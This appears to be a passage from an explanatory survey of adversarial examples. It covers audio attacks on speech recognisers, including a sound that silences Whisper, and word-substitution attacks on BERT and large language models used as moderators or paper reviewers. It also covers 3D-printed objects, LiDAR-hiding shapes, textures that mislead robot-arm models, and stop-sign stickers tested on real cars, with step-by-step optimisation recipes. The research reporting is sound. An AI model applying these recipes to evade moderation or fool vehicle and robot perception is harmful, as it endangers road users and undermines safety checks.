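Loudspeakers, room echoes and microphones all change a sound wave. In simulated rooms, the masked examples never produced their target sentence. Qin and colleagues therefore optimised the perturbation over many randomly generated rooms, a method others had developed for 3D-printed objects. In 100 simulated rooms that the attack had not used before, 63 percent of attempts then succeeded. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50 percent, and listeners still heard noise in 83 percent of the clips, compared with 6 percent of the originals. The examples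 did not fully work through real loudspeakers.

*Imperio* (2019) reports successful attacks in real rooms on recognisers that combine a neural network with an older statistical model. The attacks worked over distances of metres, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Perturbations optimised on simulated rooms worked better than those based on measurements of real ones, so an attacker would not need to know the room.

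Making the attack inaudible remained difficult. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) attacked Wav2Vec2, a more recent recogniser, using a portable speaker and a laptop's microphone. The attack simulated more than 700 room variants, the frequency range of the equipment and random shifts in timing, and Protopopov played each recording ten times. Without masking, the recogniser never transcribed the exact target and got 44 percent of the words wrong. With a small weight on masking, it transcribed the target perfectly four times out of ten and got 9 percent of the words wrong. Without the simulated rooms, the success rate fell back to zero.

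Protopopov had expected masking to weaken the attack, as it did for Qin and colleagues, but the masked version did better. Extra optimisation may explain the improvement better than masking does, because the masked version was optimised for 11.5 hours and the earlier one for only one hour. The sample was also small, at ten playbacks of one recording. The noise was still audible, and giving masking more weight would have taken more computing than Protopopov could spare, because the number of steps grew exponentially with the weight. Researchers have shown inaudible attacks on files and audible attacks through the air, but none of these experiments produced an inaudible attack that worked through the air.

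### One sound for every recording

Carlini and Wagner left open whether a single perturbation could work on any recording. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found one that comes close, for the simpler goal of making a speech recogniser transcribe nothing. Whisper, a widely used family of speech recognisers, writes its transcript piece by piece and stops when it outputs a marker for the end of the text. The researchers trained a 0.64-second sound, placed before the unchanged speech, to make Whisper output that marker first.

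On test recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the sound silenced between 97.8 and 99.7 percent of the speech, depending on which of eight Whisper models transcribed it. The average transcript shrank from about 18 words to less than one. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The recordings that the sound failed to silence were mostly long. For one of the larger models, they averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the recordings it silenced. The sound also worked on other collections of speech, and when the models were translating rather than transcribing.

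The sound is universal only across recordings, since Raina and colleagues trained a separate one for each model. They also joined it to the speech digitally, so the 97 percent figure does not apply to playback in a room. They kept it quieter than typical speech and expected it to sound like a brief burst of static. Such a sound could help hate speech evade automatic moderation, but also protect private conversations from automatic transcription.

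In a live conversation, the attacker cannot optimise against words that nobody has spoken yet. Xie and colleagues built a system that transcribes the first few seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict how the sentence will continue, and gives both the sound and the predicted text to a network that generates three seconds of noise. This takes 0.6 seconds on average, fast enough for live speech. At its strongest setting, the attack raised Wav2Vec 2.0's word error rate from 2 percent to 35.6 percent, about three times the effect of the best previous live attack. The speech had 100 times the energy of the noise. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it garbles the transcript but cannot produce a sentence the attacker has chosen.

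### When there is no small step

An attacker can raise a colour value from 120 to 121, or a sound value by one part in 65,536, but can't change a word by such a small amount. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together, and it has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point between words that corresponds to no text. The attacker therefore has to replace whole words or characters, and a reader can see every replacement.

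"Small" therefore needs a new definition. *S-GBT* (2026), a method for proving that text classifiers are robust, gives each word a set of permitted synonyms, which are its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. Each word in a sentence can stay the same or be replaced by any of its synonyms. A sentence of 20 words with eight synonyms each therefore has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, variants, and the classifier is robust for that sentence if it labels them all correctly.

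*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four limits that an attacker may have to respect: the text must keep its meaning, stay grammatical, differ from the original in only a few characters, or arouse no suspicion. An edit can meet one limit and break another. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" alters only a few letters but reverses the comparison. The limits that apply depend on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker, for example, needs good grammar.

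Carlini and Wagner mention both text and program files as discrete domains. Program files must meet a harder condition, because the altered program must still run and do the same thing as before. Changing one byte by 1 can turn an instruction into a different one or prevent the file from opening. Many malware classifiers work from a summary of the file, such as a list of the system functions it uses. A changed summary may fool the classifier without corresponding to any working program, since the parts of a program depend on one another. Success rates measured on summaries can therefore overstate the threat unless researchers also produce the altered files and check that they still work.

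### Film reviews with a few words changed

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. It needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns, not its parameters. One example is a line from a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier then labeled the review positive.

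The attack first ranks the words by how much the classifier's confidence drops when each one is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It then discards any that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model used here to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. If one of the remaining words changes the prediction, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

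Jin and colleagues attacked three classifiers on 1,000 reviews from each of two collections. MR contains single sentences of about 20 words, and IMDB contains whole reviews of about 215 words. BERT, the strongest classifier, is a language model with 110 million parameters, trained on a large body of text and then on reviews.

| Classifier | MR, before and after | IMDB, before and after |
|---|---|---|
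| Convolutional network | 78.0% → 2.8% | 89.2% → 0.0% |
| Recurrent network | 80.7% → 3.1% | 89.8% → 0.3% |
| BERT | 86.0% → 11.5% | 90.9% → 13.6% |

Against BERT, the attack changed 16.7 percent of the words in MR, about three per sentence, and 6.1 percent in IMDB, about 13 per review. The attack depended on the ranking. When the researchers replaced the same share of words at random positions in MR, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3 percent. The altered texts transferred poorly, and the two other classifiers still correctly classified about 85 percent of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT.

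To check whether the changes would also fool people, Jin and colleagues showed judges 100 MR sentences altered to fool the recurrent network. The judges' labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 92 percent of the time. On a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), the pairs scored 0.91.

### Do the altered reviews mean the same?

Morris and colleagues thought that this question was too easy, because two passages that differ by a few words look similar even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, closest to "not sure". In one of TextFooler's MR examples, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, but most people would also call the new version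 negative, so it is not an adversarial example under the definition used for images.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but required closer synonyms, greater similarity between sentences, and no new grammatical errors. On average, judges agreed that the altered sentences kept their meaning. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent on MR and from 85.0 to 13.9 percent on IMDB. Most of the original success had depended on loose synonyms. Some attacks still worked. BERT correctly labeled as negative a review that advised skipping a film and buying its soundtrack, but switched to positive when the attack changed "film" to "films".

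In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether single word substitutions from four attacks preserved meaning. Even for TextFooler, the best of the four, only 24 percent of the substitutions shown in context scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). An attack usually makes several substitutions, and the researchers counted it as valid only if every substitution was valid. If each has a 24 percent chance of being valid, the chance that three all are is 0.24³, or 1.4 percent. Taking into account how many words each attack changed, they estimated that 96 to 99 percent of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

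This estimate treats the substitutions as independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is not true. More importantly, it is stricter than the task requires. "Engineered" is not an exact synonym of "contrived", but the review remains negative, and a person would still label it correctly. Jin and colleagues measured this directly and found 92 percent agreement, although on only 100 sentences and against a weaker classifier than BERT. Both results can be right, because the substitutions often change the meaning but less often the sentiment. The objection does show that TextFooler's edits are not imperceptible in the way that a faint perturbation of a photograph is.

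*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared algorithms with people who tried to fool a classifier by swapping words in film reviews under similar rules. The people succeeded about half the time, and independent judges found the machine-made reviews about as natural and grammatical as the human-made ones. Some of the awkwardness of machine-made examples therefore comes from word-swapping itself, not from the algorithms.

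### Large language models

Current language models, which are far larger than BERT and trained on far more text, resist the simplest attacks better. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as detectors of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. An existing attack based on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases fooled them in at most about 1 percent of cases. Rewriting guided by another language model succeeded far more often. But some of the rewritten messages were short fragments of the originals that an automatic check still accepted as similar, so it is again unclear whether the attacks preserved the meaning.

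TextFooler can still do harm. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it and other attacks on language models that score scientific papers, and found that small changes to the wording could distort the assessments. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the sum of a paper's scores for eight qualities by at least one point, which is easier than reversing a verdict.

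Accidental errors also do damage. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of random typos. Hitting a neighbouring key in one word out of ten lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 90.8 to 81.5 percent. With extended reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 percent. On smaller models, adding "um" or "you know" had little effect. The researchers' explanation is that a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), whereas a filler leaves the other words intact. Spell-checking did not reliably restore the lost accuracy. Most failures on arithmetic problems came from damaged numbers, which a person might not be able to recover either.

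Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, checked this point more closely. Human experts and a language model examined samples of their altered questions and found that 99.8 percent kept all the information needed to answer them. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful type of word-level change, such as typos or misplaced spaces, lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 percentage points and those of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Paraphrases lowered both models' scores less.

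Averages like these can hide much of the instability. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, reports that swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's overall accuracy but changed about fifty of each model's answers. Some right answers became wrong, and a similar number of wrong ones became right. An attacker who can choose which questions to alter can target only those where the swap makes a right answer wrong.

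## The 3D-printed turtle classified as a rifle

Printers and cameras distort images, much as loudspeakers and microphones distort sound, and until 2016 nobody knew whether an adversarial example would survive them.

### Printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and classified the photographed pictures with Inception v3. They did not adapt the attacks for the camera. They held the phone by hand, pointed it roughly straight at the page and used normal indoor light. A program used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and crop out the individual pictures. The team tested 102 pictures for each combination of attack and perturbation limit.

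They took the pictures that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, and measured the share that it got right again in the photograph. They called this share the "destruction rate".

| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

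FGSM, the crudest attack, lost the least effectiveness when its images were photographed. At an ε of 16/255, Inception v3 correctly classified 36.3 percent of the FGSM image files and 36.4 percent of the photographs of them, compared with 79.8 percent of the photographs of unaltered pictures.

Printing only examples that had already fooled the classifier with high confidence lowered the destruction rate to 5.1 percent for FGSM at 16/255, but raised it to 60 percent for the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through delicate combinations of exact pixel values, which photographing the image disrupts. In digital tests, changes in brightness or contrast undid less than 5 percent of the examples from FGSM and the basic iterative method, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90 percent of the iterative ones.

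*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar test with an iPhone, in which printing destroyed the ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations. When the attack computed its loss from the classifier's predictions on the photographed prints, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Printing weakened the attacks more than the camera did.

### The objection from moving cars

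A phone held straight above a page photographs it from almost the same position every time, but a car's distance and angle to a road sign change as it approaches. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes would make physical adversarial examples harmless to self-driving cars.

They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which finds the objects in an image and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign and altered them with three attacks, using an ε of 51/255 for FGSM. Then they printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table gives the share of photographs in which YOLO found the stop sign.

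| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative attack cut detection by more than half, but at 1.5 metres it had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues explained that a camera has a fixed resolution, so fine patterns disappear as the sign gets further away. They also attached large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in all the others, so a car that took a majority vote over successive frames would have stopped.

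The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. YOLO detected only 28 percent of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had little room to lower the rate. Some attacks also did not weaken with distance. FGSM prints made to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier had coarser patterns, and they reduced YOLO's detection rate from 67 to 47 percent at 0.5 metres and from 30 to 7 percent at 1.5 metres. Most importantly, the attacks had optimised each picture for a single fixed view. The experiment showed that such pictures fail when the view changes, but Lu and colleagues left open whether an example could be designed for many views at once.

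### Expectation over transformation

Later that month, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that this was possible, with a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker includes the changes of view in the optimisation and looks for a texture that works on average over all of them. A texture is the flat image that wraps around a 3D model and gives it its colours. If x is the original texture and x′ the altered one, the attacker chooses x′ to

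maximise E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ].

Here t is one random combination of viewpoint, lighting and camera noise, t(x′) is the picture that the classifier receives under those conditions, and E is the average over all such combinations. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to people. It compares the two rendered pictures rather than the textures, because an observer sees only the object. The constant λ weights this penalty.

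To make a physical object, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose 40 random views of the 3D model. The object may face any direction, brightness varies by a factor of 0.5 to 2, and each colour channel by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, because colour 3D printers reproduce colours poorly.
2. Render the texture in each view. For a fixed view, every pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the whole rendering can be written as Mx′ + b. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to output the positions on the texture from which M follows.
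3. Give the 40 pictures to the classifier and use M to carry each gradient back to the texture.
4. Average the gradients and change the texture a little in that direction.
5. Repeat with a new batch, in which at least eight views are new.
6. Print the object in colour on a commercial 3D printer.

A small example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose a texture has two spots, and the attacker can lighten (+1) or darken (−1) each one. A two-class model calls the object a rifle if its score is positive, and the score depends on the view:

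view A: −1 + d₁ + 3d₂  
view B: −1 − 5d₁ + 2d₂

An attacker who considers only view A lightens both spots. From view B this is a disaster:

| Texture | P(rifle), view A | P(rifle), view B | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 27% | 27% | −1.31 |
| Both spots lighter | 95% | 2% | −2.03 |
| First darker, second lighter | 73% | 99.8% | −0.16 |

Lightening both spots is best for view A and raises the plain average of the probabilities from 27 to 49 percent. But it lowers the average log-probability, because the logarithm heavily penalises a view in which the target is almost impossible. At the unaltered texture, the gradients for the two views are proportional to (1, 3) and (−5, 2). Their average is (−2, 2.5), so the attacker darkens the first spot and lightens the second. Confidence in view A is then lower than with both spots lightened, but the classifier outputs "rifle"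 from both sides.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with Inception v3 as the classifier. They took ten 3D models, including a taxi and a teddy bear, and chose 20 random target classes for each, making a texture for every target, or 200 in all. On average, the classifier assigned 83.4 percent of the rendered views to the target class and only 1.1 percent to the correct one, though some textures were much less effective than others. The method worked better on flat pictures, with 96.4 percent assigned to the target class.

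They then printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, again choosing the targets at random. They photographed each object 100 times from different sides and heights.

| Object | Classified as the target | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

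Inception v3 classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When the attack missed its target class, it often produced a related label. After "rifle", the most frequent labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", in that order.

Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation must be larger to work across a wider range of viewpoints and other conditions, and that 3D objects generally require larger perturbations than flat pictures. Some of their examples were indistinguishable from the originals, but others had noticeable markings. A person would still call the object a turtle, but the change is easier to see than the one in the panda picture.

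### What the turtle left open

The turtle settled the question only for Inception v3, the one classifier on which the attackers reported testing the printed objects. They had full access to that model. They also chose the viewpoints, so the 82 percent figure is not an estimate of how often the attack would work from chance viewpoints. The simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance in their test, so their main objection remained largely untested.

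The turtle also filled much of each photograph, and the classifier only had to name it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. A detector also has to find the object, and the boxes it draws are never quite exact, so the pattern must still work when it is shifted inside the box. They ran two detectors on photographs of altered stop signs that had fooled classifiers, and the detectors still found the signs.

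Two months later, three of the same four researchers produced a counterexample in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and searched for a single pattern that lowered the average confidence of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, across the frames. The three patterns they found this way all reliably fooled the detector in digital video. When printed and put on a real sign, two of them worked only occasionally, and the one that worked better was also the most garish. So the structure of a detector did not rule out physical attacks, but it made them much more conspicuous.

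Physical attacks still depend on viewpoint. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs and tested flat printed patterns in them from many positions. An attack that succeeded from the view it was designed for often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. EOT that modelled the geometry of the scene widened this range. Simulations that only stretched and rotated a flat picture sometimes predicted high success at close, slanted views from which the printed pattern almost never worked.

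### Textures that mislead a robot arm

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the turtle's method from image classifiers to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. A single task runs over hundreds of frames, so the texture has to keep misleading the model as the arm moves and the camera view changes. The attack gives more weight to frames in which the scene changes abruptly. In one example, the moment of grasping got a weight of 0.90 and the start of the task got 0.20.

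The robot simulator could not provide gradients for an object's colours, so Chen and colleagues rendered the object in a second program that could, and pasted the result back into the scene. In simulation, the texture raised the average failure rate of OpenVLA, an open model, from 24.1 to 88.1 percent, and that of the newer π₀.₅ from 2.8 to 69.3 percent. Random noise on the object raised π₀.₅'s failure rate only to 7.4 percent. With a real arm and 3D-printed objects, the robot failed in about 67 percent of trials, compared with 50 to 57 percent for a flat patch that also used EOT.

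The textures also worked against other models, but less effectively. Those made for OpenVLA caused π₀.₅ to fail in 28 to 37 percent of trials, depending on the type of task. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) names transfer between models as the main obstacle to using physical attacks in practice.

### Changing the shape instead of the colour

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser pulses to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A color pattern like the turtle's would not move these points, so an attacker has to change the object's shape. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an object designed to escape detection, which the researchers printed at full size, placed on a road and scanned from a passing car.

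Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that hides the car carrying it on its roof. They started with a rounded mesh of 320 triangles, up to 1.4 metres wide, and moved its corners to minimise

Σ −IoU · log(1 − s) + λ · roughness.

The sum runs over the boxes that the detector proposes near the car, and s is the detector's confidence in a box. IoU is the area where that box overlaps the car's true box, divided by the total area the two cover. Well-placed boxes with high confidence add the most to the sum. The last term keeps the surface smooth. For detectors that provide no usable gradient, Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of meshes and keeps the best.

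Tu and colleagues digitally inserted the object into real LiDAR recordings from KITTI, a driving dataset, using the same shape on every car. It hid 77.3 percent of the cars that the detector PIXOR had previously found, 80.9 percent for a variant of PIXOR, 57.5 percent for PointPillar, and 32.3 percent for PointRCNN. They counted a car as hidden if the detector drew no box that overlapped it with an IoU above 0.7, so some "hidden" cars may still have had a badly placed box.

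Even an unaltered couch on the roof hid 23.3 percent of cars from PIXOR. After Tu and colleagues moved points on the couch's surface by at most 3 centimetres, it hid 68.6 percent, and a separate shape classifier still recognised it as a couch. Much of the weakness came from training data that contained few cars with loaded roofs. When the team retrained PIXOR with random shapes on cars and then optimised a new attack against it, the attack success rate fell from 77.3 to 14.4 percent, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

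*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Tu and colleagues' method with a plain rounded shape on the roof, using five detectors. The measure was the drop in average precision, a score that reflects both missed cars and false alarms. On PointPillar, Tu and colleagues' method lowered the score by 12.2 percent and the plain shape lowered it by 7.1 percent. On PV-RCNN, the plain shape lowered it more, by 6.5 percent compared with 2.3. An improved attack beat both on all five detectors, but in a driving simulator the plain shape was still the most harmful on two of them. Any claim about an adversarial shape therefore needs a comparison with an ordinary object of the same size.

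*OBJVanish* (2025) reports that varying a single object did not produce an attack that works across LiDAR detectors, but combining several objects worked on most of them. It uses such combinations to generate people whom the detectors miss, carrying or accompanied by objects, and tests them in simulation and in real scenes.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes shapes that fooled camera and LiDAR models at the same time, which suggests that using both sensors does not necessarily protect a car. The researchers altered a traffic cone, a toy car and a bench and rendered them into driving scenes for models that included those of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. Both models missed the object in at least 91 percent of the scenes, and they missed the cone and the bench in all 100. In a survey, 105 people generally found the altered cone as innocent-looking as an ordinary one.

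## Stickers on a stop sign, and tests on cars on sale

An attack on a road sign has to work outdoors as a car approaches from a distance, and the attacker can alter only the sign's surface. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made a classifier label a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit by putting black and white stickers on it. News reports warned that such stickers could confuse self-driving cars, but the experiment used a research model and did not test any car's own sign recognition.

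### Colours a printer can produce

Part of the method came from an attack on face recognition. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first altered photographs of faces digitally, and fooled a network by changing each colour value by an average of only 1.7 out of 255. But printing and scanning a pattern shifted its colours by an average of 22.9. A faint perturbation would be lost in that error, so they put a strong pattern on a small area, the front of a pair of glasses. The frames covered about 6.5 percent of the image and cost 22 cents to print.

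To keep the pattern within the printer's range, Sharif and colleagues added a non-printability score to the attack's objective. For a colour c and a list of printable colours p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is the product of the distances between them:

NPS(c) = |c − p₁| × |c − p₂| × |c − p₃| × …

If c is printable, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A grey of 0.5 scores 0, whereas white, at 1.0, scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. The researchers found the printable colours by printing a palette and photographing it, then reduced the list to 30 to save computing time. Another term penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly.

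Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. The networks failed to recognise them in 80 to 100 percent of the photographs, although one man needed larger frames to fool one of the two networks. Passing as a particular person was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88 percent of his photographs, but another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16 percent.

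### Where to put the stickers

Eykholt and colleagues combined the printability score with a mask, M, a grid with a 1 wherever a sticker may go and a 0 everywhere else. They looked for the perturbation δ that would

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + E[ loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), target) ].

The first term limits the size of the change, and the second keeps its colours printable. The third is the average loss for the target class over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ moves, scales and rotates the pattern to fit the sign in each picture. This is similar to expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues used for the printed turtle, but they had only simulated the changes of view. Eykholt and colleagues also photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, because a simulation can miss physical effects.

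The researchers chose where to put the stickers in two steps. First they let the perturbation cover the whole sign and penalised the total size of its changes, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves the ones that affect the classifier most. Then they placed a mask over those areas, shaped it to resemble graffiti, and computed the perturbation again within it. The result is plainly visible, but the researchers relied on people ignoring it as ordinary vandalism.

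### Tests on foot and from a car

The team built two classifiers, one for 17 types of US sign and one for German signs, with US stop signs substituted for German stop signs. They photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. In a second test, they mounted a phone in a car, filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph from about 76 metres away, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that received the attackers' chosen label, a speed limit of 45 for the US classifier and 80 for the German one.

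| Alteration | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign, with subtle changes | US | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti | US | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The US classifier labelled the unaltered stop sign correctly in every test image. When the black and white stickers fooled it from the fixed positions, its confidence in the wrong label ranged from 37 to 79 percent, far below the near-certainty that digital attacks often produce.

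The researchers cropped each image by hand to match the pictures they had used to design the attack, so neither classifier had to find the sign. Lu and colleagues pointed out that cropping a sign closely and resizing it to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle, the conditions being tested. Eykholt and colleagues later tried looser, partly random crops. With these, the stickers made the US classifier give the chosen label in 70 percent of cases and any wrong label in 90 percent. For the German classifier, the figures were 60 and 100 percent. Precise cropping therefore helped the attackers choose the error, but they could cause errors without it.

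A follow-up paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), extended the attack to uncropped images and the detector YOLO v2. YOLO v2 divides an image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. Hiding a stop sign requires keeping its probability low in every box, so the researchers minimised the highest stop-sign probability among them. They also varied the sign's position, size and perspective during the optimisation, since different cells process the sign as it moves across the picture.

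Stickers on a stop sign hid it from the YOLO v2 detector in 85 percent of video frames indoors and 63.5 percent outdoors, at distances up to about 9 metres. A poster designed to fool YOLO v2 also hid the sign from another detector, Faster R-CNN, in 40.2 percent of outdoor frames. Eykholt and colleagues left tests with moving vehicles and real self-driving cars to later work.

### Four cars on a parking roof

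In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried such attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They borrowed or rented the cars and drove them on the roof of a car park. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models (from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai) without revealing which four they had tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which made five pairs of car and sign type.

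Manufacturers do not publish their models, so the researchers computed the stickers on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They used three published methods for hiding signs, RP2 (the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method) and the later SIB and FTE. The three methods, two surrogates and five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations. The team drove each car past each sign three times in sunshine, at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the stop sign before passing it, or did not display the 25 mph limit when passing that sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

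| Method | Success against other models in the original paper | Successful drives in the car tests |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 6 of 90 (6.67%) |

Of the 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, 28 had no effect. The other two, which used different attacks on the same car, hid the stop sign on all three drives. Four of the five pairs of car and sign therefore resisted all six attacks, and the average success rate of 6.67 percent doesn't represent any individual car. The success rates originally reported for the attacks also didn't predict which would work. FTE had the highest rate, and its inventors had reported success against an unidentified commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

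Poor reproduction probably does not explain why the attacks failed. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three methods because the original code was not public. Under the original conditions, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published rates, and their version of SIB did better than the original. The cars also could not have used maps to identify the signs, because no map lists a temporary sign on a parking roof.

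The comparison with 51.6 percent is less straightforward because the original papers generally counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. The sample is also small. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023, but this figure includes every car sold by all five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

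### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to a feature they called spatial memorisation. Once a car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past. This suits the display's purpose, because a stop sign matters until the car reaches it and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards.

The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after it disappears.

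Memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. It has the opposite effect on an attack that makes a false sign appear, which has to succeed only once. Suppose a camera takes 20 frames as the car approaches, one recognised frame is enough for the car to store the sign, and the result in each frame is independent of the others:

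- An attack that hides a real sign with 90 percent success per frame works on 0.9²⁰ of drives, or 12 percent.
- An attack that produces a false sign with only 10 percent success per frame works on 1 − 0.9²⁰ of drives, or 88 percent.

Neighbouring frames look alike and tend to succeed or fail together, so real frames are not independent. If all 20 frames gave the same result, the figures would return to 90 and 10 percent. The true values lie between these and the figures for independent frames, depending on how much the view changes during the approach.

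Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into two metrics. They divide the distance d over which a car can detect a sign into n equal segments and measure the attack's success rate in each, f₁ to fₙ. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign, it has d/(vt) chances to do so, or k = d/(nvt) per segment. The estimated success rates for a whole drive are

hiding: f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

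false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ.

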